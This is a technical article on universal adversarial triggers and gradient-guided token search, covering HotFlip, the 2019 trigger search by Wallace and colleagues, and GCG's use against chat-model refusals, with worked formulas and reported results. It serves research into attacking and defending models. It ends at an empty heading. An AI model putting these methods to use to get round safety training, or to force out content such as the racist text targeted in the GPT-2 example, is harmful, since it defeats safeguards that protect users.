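# Universal adversarial triggers and gradient-guided search over tokens

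## What a token search works with

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words or word fragments that pushes a language model toward a chosen output when added to an input, whatever that input is about. Wallace, Feng and colleagues named these triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) and found them for models that judge film reviews or answer questions about a paragraph, and for the text generator GPT-2. A search program starts from filler text, repeatedly swaps one fragment for another, and keeps the swaps that bring the model closer to the output the attacker wants.

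Triggers matter for security because finding one takes skill, but anyone who has one can paste it into an input. They are also useful for research, because a sequence that works on nearly every input points to a general pattern in the model's behavior, while an attack on one sentence may depend on some quirk of that sentence. The search method predates the term "universal adversarial trigger". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used an early form of it to change single letters in news stories. In 2023, researchers used a method descended from it, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), to make chat models answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

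### From text to numbers

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. English tokens mostly match words, but German ones do not. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives vocabulary sizes of about 128,000 tokens for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

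A token's number is only a label (token 4,000 is not twice token 2,000), so the model computes with the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3 70B, each row holds 8,192 numbers, and the whole table holds more than a billion.

One can describe the choice of a row as a multiplication. Write the token as a one-hot vector $x$, with a 1 at the token's own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and call the table $E$. Then the embedding is

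$$e = xE.$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with the embedding rows (0.2, 1.0), (0.9, −0.3) and (−0.5, 0.4), the second token has the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives zero times the first row, plus one times the second, plus zero times the third, which is the second row, (0.9, −0.3). *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) defines a model's embedding layer as this product.

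The token search depends on writing the embedding lookup as a product of a one-hot vector and the embedding matrix. The instruction "take row 2" can't be differentiated, but a product can, so one can calculate how the model's output would change if the 1 shrank a little and the 0 at another token's place grew. No text corresponds to such a blend, but a search can use the result to guess which token to try next.

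### Four tasks

Most of the experiments on triggers use one of four tasks, and what counts as "the output the attacker wants" differs among them.

Sentiment classification labels a text as favourable or unfavourable. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate it with sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences. Their example model correctly gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive. It wrongly gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only a 0.18 probability of being negative, although no attacker had altered the sentence.

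Entailment, also called natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the sentence "A man is making music" follows, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" is neutral because it might or might not be true. Wallace and colleagues used the SNLI dataset, which labels each example as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

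In this kind of reading comprehension, the model answers a question by choosing the first and last tokens of a span in a paragraph. In one example from the dataset SQuAD, the paragraph describes Nikola Tesla's daily walks, the question is "Why did he walk?", and the correct span is the single word "exercise". An attacker who can add text to the paragraph can therefore insert a false answer and try to get the model to choose it.

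Open-ended generation has no fixed list of answers. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Because a fluent model continues from whatever the user has typed, forcing it to produce one exact sentence for every input is nearly impossible, so Wallace and colleagues aimed for a kind of content instead.

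### Loss and gradient

A search needs one number that measures how far the model is from the output in question. That number is the loss. For a classifier the usual choice, cross-entropy, comes down to a short formula, which the course slides *Text Classification* (2026) also give:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y$ on input $x$. A probability near 1 makes the loss nearly 0, and a probability near 0 makes it very large. Take the comedy review again, and use natural logarithms. The loss for "positive" is −log 0.91, about 0.09. The loss for "negative", which has the remaining probability of 0.09, is about 2.41. An attacker who wants the review to come out negative works on that second number and tries to bring it down.

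The other tasks need only small changes. For a marked span, Wallace and colleagues add the losses for the first and last tokens. For generated text, the attacker can add up a term for each token of the target text. If the sequence has to work on any input, the attacker averages the loss over many inputs.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number in the input. For a single embedding with $d$ numbers it is

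$$\nabla_e L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_d}\right).$$

If the third entry is −2, raising the third number of the embedding by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Computing the whole list takes one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which works back through it. Developers train models with the same calculation, but they take the slopes with respect to the model's weights and adjust those, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

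These slopes are accurate only near the point where they are computed, and the loss may behave quite differently if the embedding moves far from it. Attacks on images can stay close to that point by changing pixels slightly, but attacks on text have to swap whole tokens, which can move the embedding a long way.

### Small steps in images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that answer. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that the two are equivalent when there are only two possible labels.

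Image classifiers gave the field its best-known cases. The attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small to notice, in the direction that hurts the model most, and the label changes while the picture looks the same. At first each picture needed its own alteration. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one alteration could serve for all pictures. They looked for a single pattern $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

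$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to picture $x$. The first condition keeps the pattern faint, and the second requires that adding it change the label of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of pictures. In the main test, no pixel value could change by more than 10, while the largest pixel value in a picture is about 250 on average.

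Their procedure goes through a set of pictures one at a time. When the current pattern doesn't change a picture's label, the procedure computes the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern changes enough of the labels. With 10,000 training pictures, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures count every changed label, whether or not the original was right. A pattern made from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed one network's labels on more than 30% of new pictures.

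The patterns also worked on networks other than the one that produced them, but at lower rates, from 39% to 74%. Retraining one network on altered pictures helped only a little, since a new pattern still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not choose the wrong label, and most fooled pictures received one of a few dominant labels. Wallace and colleagues, who later presented their triggers as a new form of universal perturbation for text, did aim for a chosen output.

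### No small steps in text

The method used on images does not carry over directly to text. Pixel values are also discrete, but their steps are so fine that a slightly altered picture is still a valid picture. A slightly altered embedding falls between the rows of the embedding table and matches no token. If the attacker rounds it to the nearest row, a small enough change gives back the original token, and a larger one gives a different token. Some earlier researchers added noise to word embeddings to train more robust models, but as Ebrahimi and colleagues note, that work never produced altered sentences that could be written down.

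A short distance in the embedding table also doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning. A word's nearest neighbours often include its opposite, because opposites turn up in similar sentences. Roth and colleagues give the examples of "fast" and "slow", and "east" and "west". If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a review, the model ought to change its label, so the change doesn't show a flaw in the model.

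Models that read character by character have the reverse problem, because a change that a reader barely notices can greatly alter the model's internal representation. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one letter in a news item about the centenary of Soweto, the South African township, and their classifier's label went from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. They also found that one wrong letter in "local" gave the model a vector whose nearest neighbour was "moral".

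Adding a trigger avoids the problem of changing a text's meaning, because the original text stays as it is and the extra tokens go before or after it. A reader will notice them, but the review or paragraph still has the same right answer. Choosing the tokens is still difficult because the gradient is reliable only for small changes to an embedding, and text can only be changed by replacing whole tokens.

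### Access, transfer and keeping score

To compute a gradient, the attacker needs the model's weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Withholding the weights protects a model less than it seems to, because a sequence found on one model may also work on another, which is called transfer. An attacker without the weights of a company's model can train or download a similar model, run the search there, and try the result on the target.

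The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack gets the intended output, and it depends heavily on how a study judges success. Wallace and colleagues count a reading-comprehension attack as a success only if the marked span matches the planted answer exactly, which leaves little room for dispute. Free text is much harder to judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks, which send chat models requests in languages with little training data. They measured a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the replies for keywords and 2.7% when another model graded the replies under stricter instructions. Success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the scoring rules match.

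Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N},$$

which is also what one gets by averaging the loss per token and undoing the logarithm. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* works it out for a language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. The figure thus belongs to a text and a model together. Ordinary prose scores low on a good model and gibberish scores high, and since nothing in the attacker's loss rewards readable text, the sequences that a plain search finds are often gibberish.

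### The size of the search

Suppose a trigger has five positions and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's. The number of possible triggers is 50,000 to the fifth power, about 3 × 10²³. A computer that tested a million triggers per second would need about ten billion years to test them all. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible triggers is about a hundred times larger.

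Changing one position at a time shrinks the search, but each step still offers about 250,000 possible swaps. To measure one swap exactly, the attacker has to run the model on every input in the batch, so with 100 inputs, measuring them all takes 25 million runs per step. One backward pass over the same batch gives a rough estimate for every swap, and the attacker can then do exact runs for only the few that look best.

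## Estimating the effect of a token swap from one gradient (2016 to 2018)

A slightly shifted embedding matches no token, so an attacker has to use the gradient to choose a real word. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used only the gradient's direction, searching the dictionary for a word whose embedding lay roughly in that direction from the original word's.

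The attack targeted a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and its dictionary held 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. To attack a review, the program picks a word and computes the slope of the current label's score with respect to each of the word's 128 numbers, keeping only the sign of each slope. It then looks for the dictionary word whose embedding numbers are lower than the current ones where the slope is positive and higher where it is negative. It swaps in that word and repeats with other words until the label changes.

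The attack changed the network's prediction on all 2,000 training reviews by altering an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. Before the attack, the network classified all of those reviews correctly but was right on only 78.21% of new reviews, so it was not a strong model to test against. The altered text also read badly. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became a sentence that starts "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

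Keeping only the signs also discards the size of each slope and the distance to the new word, so a slope of 5 counts the same as a slope of 0.01.

### A swap as a direction

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues first posted in December 2017, uses both the slopes and the distances. It treats a swap as a direction, so it doesn't need to move an embedding first and then look for a word.

Take one position in a text, with the one-hot vector $x$ that has its 1 at the current token $a$. To replace $a$ with another token $b$, add the vector

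$$v = (0, \ldots, -1, \ldots, 1, \ldots, 0),$$

which has −1 at the place of $a$, +1 at the place of $b$ and 0 everywhere else. The −1 cancels the old 1 and the +1 writes a new one, so $x+v$ is exactly the one-hot vector of $b$.

The slope of the loss $L$ along $v$, its directional derivative, is the dot product of the gradient with $v$. Only two entries of $v$ differ from zero, so only two terms survive:

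$$L(x+v) - L(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x L \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}.$$

The estimated change in loss is the gradient entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one. This first-order estimate treats the loss as having the same slope all the way from the old token to the new one.

Suppose an alphabet has four letters, the text has the second letter at some position, and the gradient of the loss there is (0.3, −0.2, 1.1, 0.4). Subtracting −0.2 from each of the other entries gives the estimated increase in loss from each swap, which is 0.5 for the first letter, 1.3 for the third and 0.6 for the fourth. An attacker who wants to raise the loss for the correct label would try the third letter.

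Because the embedding is a product, $e = xE$, the gradient also has entries for letters that don't occur in the text. For a text of $n$ characters and a vocabulary of $|V|$, the gradient is a table with $n$ rows and $|V|$ columns. One forward pass and one backward pass fill the whole table, which is enough to rank every possible single swap.

### The same estimate with embeddings

Most later work writes the estimate with embeddings. If the entry $x_b$ grows by a small amount, the embedding gains that amount of row $b$ of the table $E$. The gradient entry for token $b$ is therefore the dot product of its embedding $e_b$ with the gradient at the embedding, and the difference of two entries becomes

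$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L.$$

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this form to attack translation systems. They point out that a single matrix multiplication gives the estimates for all positions and all words, and that it takes no more computation than the model uses to score its whole vocabulary. The formula also holds for models that read pieces of words, though in those models a swap can change how the tokenizer splits the text.

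At any one position, the term $e_a \cdot \nabla_e L$ is the same for every candidate, so *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) leaves it out and ranks candidates by $e_b \cdot \nabla_e L$ alone. An attacker who compares swaps at different positions has to include it. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) still uses the shorter score, applying it to passages that an attacker plants in a document collection so that a search system returns them.

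A small example with two-number embeddings shows how the estimate ranks candidates. The current token sits at (0, 0), the attacker wants the loss to be low, and the gradient there is (−2, −1). Three tokens could replace it:

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = −2 |
| B | (0, 3) | −2 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | −2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = −1.5 |

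B has the best estimate, even though the loss falls only half as steeply in B's direction as in A's. This is because the estimate multiplies slope by distance, and B is three units away while A is one. The estimate therefore tends to favour distant tokens, for which a slope measured at (0, 0) is least reliable, so an attacker can't simply trust the estimate of −3 for B.

The loss falls as either number rises, and C is the only candidate that raises both. The sign-matching rule that Papernot and colleagues used would therefore have chosen C, but the dot product ranks it last.

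The original HotFlip was untargeted and picked the swap with the largest estimated rise in the loss for the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired output and picks the swap with the largest estimated fall in that loss, as in the example. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used both versions to make a translation system drop a chosen word or replace it with another. When translating from German, dropping a word took an average of 1.9 character changes, compared with 6.5 for random edits. Replacing a word was much harder. When the replacement was the model's hundredth most likely choice, the success rate was less than a tenth of that for its second choice.

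### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

The character model that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked stores each word in a row of fixed length and fills the unused places with a padding symbol, so insertions and deletions are both series of swaps. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attacker swaps the "t" for "!" and the padding after it for "t". To turn "actor" into "actr", the attacker swaps the "o" for "r" and the old "r" for padding. The estimated effect of an edit is the sum of the estimates for its swaps.

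Longer chains of swaps would tend to get larger sums because they have more terms, so HotFlip divides each sum by the length of the edit's vector before comparing edits of different kinds. The vector for $N$ swaps contains $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ of +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$. This correction made little difference in the later translation work.

Fooling a model often takes several changes, and the number of combinations grows very fast. A text of 44 characters over an alphabet of 80 has 3,520 single swaps and about six million pairs. Beam search avoids trying them all by keeping only the $b$ best altered texts after each change and extending each by one more change. It stops when the model gives a wrong label or the attacker reaches the limit of $r$ changes.

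If the attacker measures the true loss of every extension, the number of model runs grows in proportion to $b \times r \times n \times |V|$. With a beam of five, each further change to the 44-character text takes 17,600 runs. HotFlip needs one forward and one backward pass for each text in the beam, so the number of passes grows with $b \times r$, regardless of text length or vocabulary size. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up the estimated effects of the changes, each taken from a fresh gradient on the text as it stood before that change.

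Ebrahimi and colleagues timed both searches on 100 short texts, using a beam of ten for the gradient search and five for the search by true loss. Both searches fooled the model on every text.

| Changes needed | Share of texts, true loss | Time, true loss | Share of texts, gradient | Time, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 s | 34% | 0.11 s |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 s | 29% | 0.93 s |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 s | 37% | 2.7 s |

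The gradient search needed about one more change per text than the search by true loss, because its top-ranked swap was often not the best one, but it ran roughly 75 to 260 times faster. The search by true loss would be even slower with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words instead of 80 characters.

### Fooling a news classifier

The main test used AG's News, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues altered at most 10% of a story's characters and no more than one character per word. They also ruled out any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, since that could change the meaning.

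On average, the attack changed 4.1% of a story's characters, or 5.28% when it had to push the classifier to at least 90% confidence in the wrong label. It met this stricter requirement for more than 90% of stories. The same number of random changes fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time, and a beam search that used random numbers in place of the gradient fooled it 6.2% of the time. The attack therefore succeeded mainly because it used the gradient, and only slightly because the classifier was sensitive to typos in general.

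Edits that fooled the classifier hardly affected human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three crowd workers label each of 600 stories, half of which contained such edits. The median worker labeled 87.49% of the clean stories and 85.71% of the edited ones correctly.

HotFlip's letter swaps need a model that takes letters as input. Models such as BERT, Google's widely used 2018 text encoder, take pieces of words instead, so they have no one-hot vector for a letter. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched without gradients. They tested which positions in a text were most sensitive, then tried every character there by running the model. Their edits still changed BERT's label on 98.51% of the AG's News stories it had first classified correctly, with 3.68 edits on average.

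### Training on the altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered examples to each batch while a model learns, so it is practical only if making them takes little compute. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) kept the computation low by adding noise to the word embeddings. With HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues could train on real altered stories. They took the top-ranked swaps from a single backward pass and applied them all at once, to as many as 20% of the characters. Training took four to five times as long as usual.

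The classifier's error on clean stories fell from 8.27% to 7.65%. The attacker's success rate on stories the classifier had first labelled correctly fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off part of the network during training, reduced the success rate only to 93.59%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that training on their altered stories worked better than training with noise added to the embeddings.

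The attack still worked on about seven in ten stories, partly because the training examples came from the quick one-pass version of the attack, while the test used the stronger beam search.

Training on adversarial edits also doesn't protect a model well against other kinds of damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. On French, an attack that altered each word once lowered an ordinary model's score from 37.54 to 5.36. A model trained on such edits scored 31.94 under the attack and lost almost nothing on clean text, but it scored only 7.78 when a program scrambled the letters of each word at random.

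A guarantee against every possible edit is harder to get. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, counted up to 85,686 texts within one character edit of a single AG's News story. They built a small classifier with a provable limit on how far one edit can move its scores. If the correct label leads by more than that limit, no single edit can change the answer. Their best model classified 74.80% of clean stories correctly, and it was guaranteed to stay correct under any one edit for 38.80% of stories and under any two for 13.93%. When they tested all possible one-character edits on the same model, 62.07% of stories were still classified correctly, so the guarantee leaves out many stories that no single edit can change. The model's accuracy on clean text is also far below the roughly 92% of the ordinary classifier that HotFlip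 attacked.

### Swapping words

The same estimate ranks swaps of whole words, but these can easily change a sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the swaps when they attacked a sentiment classifier for film reviews. A word and its replacement had to have similar embeddings and be the same part of speech. The attacker could not replace function words such as "the" or substitute another form of the same word.

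Under these rules they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, a reviewer called a film's title a "good" name for a movie so obtuse, and replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the label of this plainly negative sentence. For 32 of the 41, at least four of five crowd workers agreed that the sentiment had not changed.

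The 2% success rate was low mainly because the attack had to preserve a sentence's meaning while rewriting part of it, so it isn't good evidence that word-level models are robust. Without such rules, Papernot and colleagues flipped every review they tried, although on a different model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one word with a misspelling that the model didn't know, their success rate rose to 22.1%.

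### One attack for each text

All of these attacks run a new search for every input. The gradient depends on the whole text, so a swap that raises the loss in one story may lower it in another. The edits also apply to particular words, so changing a letter in "mood" doesn't help against a story that doesn't contain the word. The attackers had no reason to look for a more general edit, since they aimed to change each text as little as possible and stopped searching as soon as the label flipped.

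Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-to-Black* that a main drawback of HotFlip is having to run a full search for each text, without using anything from earlier searches. They trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices of position and letter, which made an attack 19 to 39 times faster. They then tested the network on Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity and whose weights are not public. The network's edits removed the "toxic" label from 42% of 136 toxic comments. The network still had to produce a different edit for each comment, and in the same year Wallace and colleagues asked whether a single sequence could work on any input.

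## One sequence for every input: the universal trigger search (2019)

In 2019 several groups began looking for one sequence that would fool a model on any text, instead of searching for a new change to each text. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found changes that worked on any picture, and two members of that team then tried the same for text. Later researchers mostly adopted the version by Wallace and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019.

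An attacker needs the model's weights only while searching for a universal sequence, and can then add that sequence to texts written after the search.

### The objective

Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger that solves

$$\underset{\mathbf{t}_{adv}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}))\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is one input text, such as a film review, and $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ is the trigger. The semicolon joins the two, with the trigger in front. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the output of the model $f$ on the joined text is close to $\tilde{y}$, the output the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts drawn from $\mathcal{T}$, the kind of input the attacker expects, and "arg min" picks the trigger with the lowest average loss. Without the averaging, the formula describes an ordinary targeted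 attack on one text.

In practice the attacker averages over a sample. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), a paper on detecting triggers, gives the objective for a classifier as a sum:

$$-\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq\tilde{y}} \log p(\tilde{y}\mid \mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}_i).$$

The sum leaves out texts whose correct label $y_i$ is already the target, since the attacker has nothing to change there.

The trigger with the lowest average loss may not flip the most labels. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label three positive reviews negative. Trigger A gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 on two of them and 0.01 on the third, so its average loss is about 1.61. Trigger B gives 0.45 on all three, for an average of 0.80. The search would keep B, although A flips two reviews and B flips none. Attackers use the loss anyway because it has a gradient, while the number of flipped labels stays flat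 until a label changes.

A trigger could also work on the texts used in the search but fail on others, so Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of each dataset and measured success on another. For SQuAD, whose official test set is hidden, they searched on 2,000 examples held out from the training data and measured success on the public development set.

### The search

The search repeats a short cycle:

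1. Choose the trigger's length. Longer triggers work better, but readers notice them more easily.
2. Fill every position with a neutral token: "the" for models that read words, "a" for models that read characters or pieces of words.
3. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, run the model, and compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
4. At each position, compute the first-order estimate for every token in the vocabulary and shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimates.
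5. Start at the leftmost position. Try each shortlisted token there, run the model on the batch to measure the true loss, and keep the best few sequences, which form the beam. Extend each of them with the shortlist for the next position, and so on to the end.
6. Take the best sequence as the new trigger and go back to step 3, until the loss stops falling.

The search scores tokens with HotFlip's estimate, but uses the gradient averaged over a whole batch. If the gradient strongly favors a token on one review and disfavors it equally on another, the two cancel out and the token gets a middling score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that help on most of the batch.

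Step 4 takes little computing, and most of the work is in the exact checks. For GPT-2, six positions and about 50,000 tokens give roughly 300,000 possible single swaps. Wallace and colleagues shortlisted 100 tokens per position and kept only the best sequence each time, so each cycle needed 600 exact checks.

The search uses one gradient for all the positions, so the gradient may be partly out of date by the last position if tokens further left have changed. The exact checks limit the resulting error because they measure each candidate together with the new tokens.

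The starting word matters little. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token closest to the average of all embeddings and got similar results. When they ran the search from several random starts, the final losses were close, so a model has several triggers that work about equally well. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) still used the same neutral start and the same estimate.

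### Shortlists and beams

Earlier work had also checked a shortlist exactly. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) tested whether a dialogue model trained on polite conversations could be made to insult its user. They went through the input one position at a time, took the 100 words that the gradient ranked highest, ran the model on each, and kept a word if it lowered the loss. They stopped when a full sweep brought no improvement. Their search computed a new gradient at every position and looked for one whole input for each insulting reply, whereas a trigger has to work in front of any input.

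Wallace and colleagues used different settings for different tasks:

| Model and task | What the search fills in | Shortlist | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, word-based model | three words | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, ELMo-based model | four characters | 20 | 3 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | one word | 40 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | the words around a fixed answer | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation (GPT-2) | six word pieces | 100 | 1 |

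In a test on a sentiment classifier with a five-word trigger and a beam of one, lengthening only the candidate shortlist helped a great deal. A shortlist of one keeps only the candidate the gradient ranks first, so the gain shows that this candidate is often not the best one, as HotFlip's timing test had already suggested.

A wider beam gave little or no improvement on classifiers, but it substantially improved the attacks on reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that each trigger word in a classifier attack shifts the prediction toward the target label on its own, so choosing the best word at each position in turn works well enough. Making a model mark a planted answer requires a combination of words, and the best first word may depend on the words that follow it. On SNLI the trigger is a single word, so there are no later positions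 for a beam to consider. Ebrahimi and colleagues had also used a beam in their translation work for their hardest task, replacing one chosen word with another.

The three searches also rank the sequences in the beam differently. HotFlip added up the estimated effects of the changes. In their translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues used the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next change, which worked better. Wallace and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then ranked them by true loss.

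### Models without a fixed table of words

The estimate needs a table with one embedding for each candidate. ELMo, a text encoder from 2018, has no such table for words because it computes each word's embedding from the sentence around it. But it reads words as characters, and each character has a fixed embedding. Wallace and colleagues therefore attacked ELMo one character at a time, starting from "aaaa" to build a four-character nonsense word. They limited the search to the 94 ordinary keyboard characters so that it could not insert the special symbols ELMo uses to mark the start and end of a word. That leaves about 78 million possible four-character words.

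Models that read pieces of words pose a different problem, because the search picks tokens but an attacker has to submit text, which the tokenizer may split differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, give the example of "##oot" in BERT's vocabulary, where the hash signs mark a piece that appears only inside words. When this token is written out as text and tokenized again, it becomes three tokens.

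Michel and colleagues had called this an interesting challenge beyond the scope of their work on translation. Wallace and colleagues turn the trigger back into text after every replacement and split it into tokens again, so the search continues from the tokens the model will receive. They found that the problem rarely affected the search with triggers of three to six tokens. Li and colleagues avoided it by allowing only whole words, which make up 76.6% of BERT's vocabulary, and their attack did about as well.

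### Three losses

Only the loss changes from one task to the next. For a classifier it is the cross-entropy for the target label.

For reading comprehension, the attacker chooses a false answer and fixes it inside the trigger, so the search can change only the words around it. The loss is the usual span-prediction loss, with the false answer as the target. Wallace and colleagues ran one search for each kind of question (why, who, when and where), looking for a trigger that would work with any paragraph and any question of that kind.

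For GPT-2 they wanted racist text on any subject, so the target is a set of racist statements. For one statement of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the statement's $i$-th token after the trigger, the user's text and the statement so far. The attacker averages this sum over the statements and the users' texts. As $p_i$ rises, $1-p_i$ shrinks and its logarithm falls, so minimizing the sum makes the statements more likely. Michel and colleagues had used the same sum the other way round. They put the correct translation in the place of the target statement and maximized the sum to make errors more likely.

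The usual loss, which adds up $-\log p_i$, would also make the statements more likely, but it gives the most weight to the tokens that the model finds least likely, while the GPT-2 loss gives the most weight to tokens that are already likely. If a token has a probability of 0.01, raising it by 0.001 lowers the usual loss by about 0.1 and the GPT-2 loss by only about 0.001. At a probability of 0.9, the same rise lowers the usual loss by about 0.001 and the GPT-2 loss by about 0.01. The usual loss therefore suits an attacker who wants to force out one exact sentence, since every unlikely token in it has to become likely. Wallace and colleagues don't explain their choice, but the GPT-2 loss suits an attacker who wants similar content and doesn't need any particular sentence.

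At first they used racist tweets as the targets and non-racist tweets as the user inputs. Later they found that thirty short statements they wrote themselves worked about as well, even when they left user inputs out of the search. The resulting trigger still worked when placed before users' texts.

### How many texts the search needs

If a search can leave out the user's text, the dataset may matter less than its place in the objective implies. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) report in *MINIMAL* that the 2019 search used 900 examples for film reviews and 9,000 for SNLI. An attacker may not have these examples, since companies often publish a model but keep its training data private.

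Singla and colleagues used the model itself to generate substitutes for real reviews. They started with a row of "the"s and swapped words, using the same first-order estimate, until the model was very confident that the text belonged to a given class. The resulting texts were lists of strongly positive or negative words, and 300 of them replaced the 900 real reviews. On one sentiment classifier, the trigger from real reviews and the trigger from substitutes both cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both triggers contain plainly negative words such as "useless", which can reasonably lead a model to call a review negative. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary.

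Li and colleagues went further and used a single example. The gradient from one text is unreliable, so in each step they made ten altered copies of the text's embeddings and combined their gradients. One version added random noise, and the other scaled the embeddings down by different amounts. In most of their tests on 2021-era classifiers, whichever version did better was more than half as successful as the full search, but in some others both failed badly. On Yelp reviews, the full search fooled one convolutional network (a model that scans short runs of words) every time, and neither single-example version ever did.

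### Stepping through embedding space

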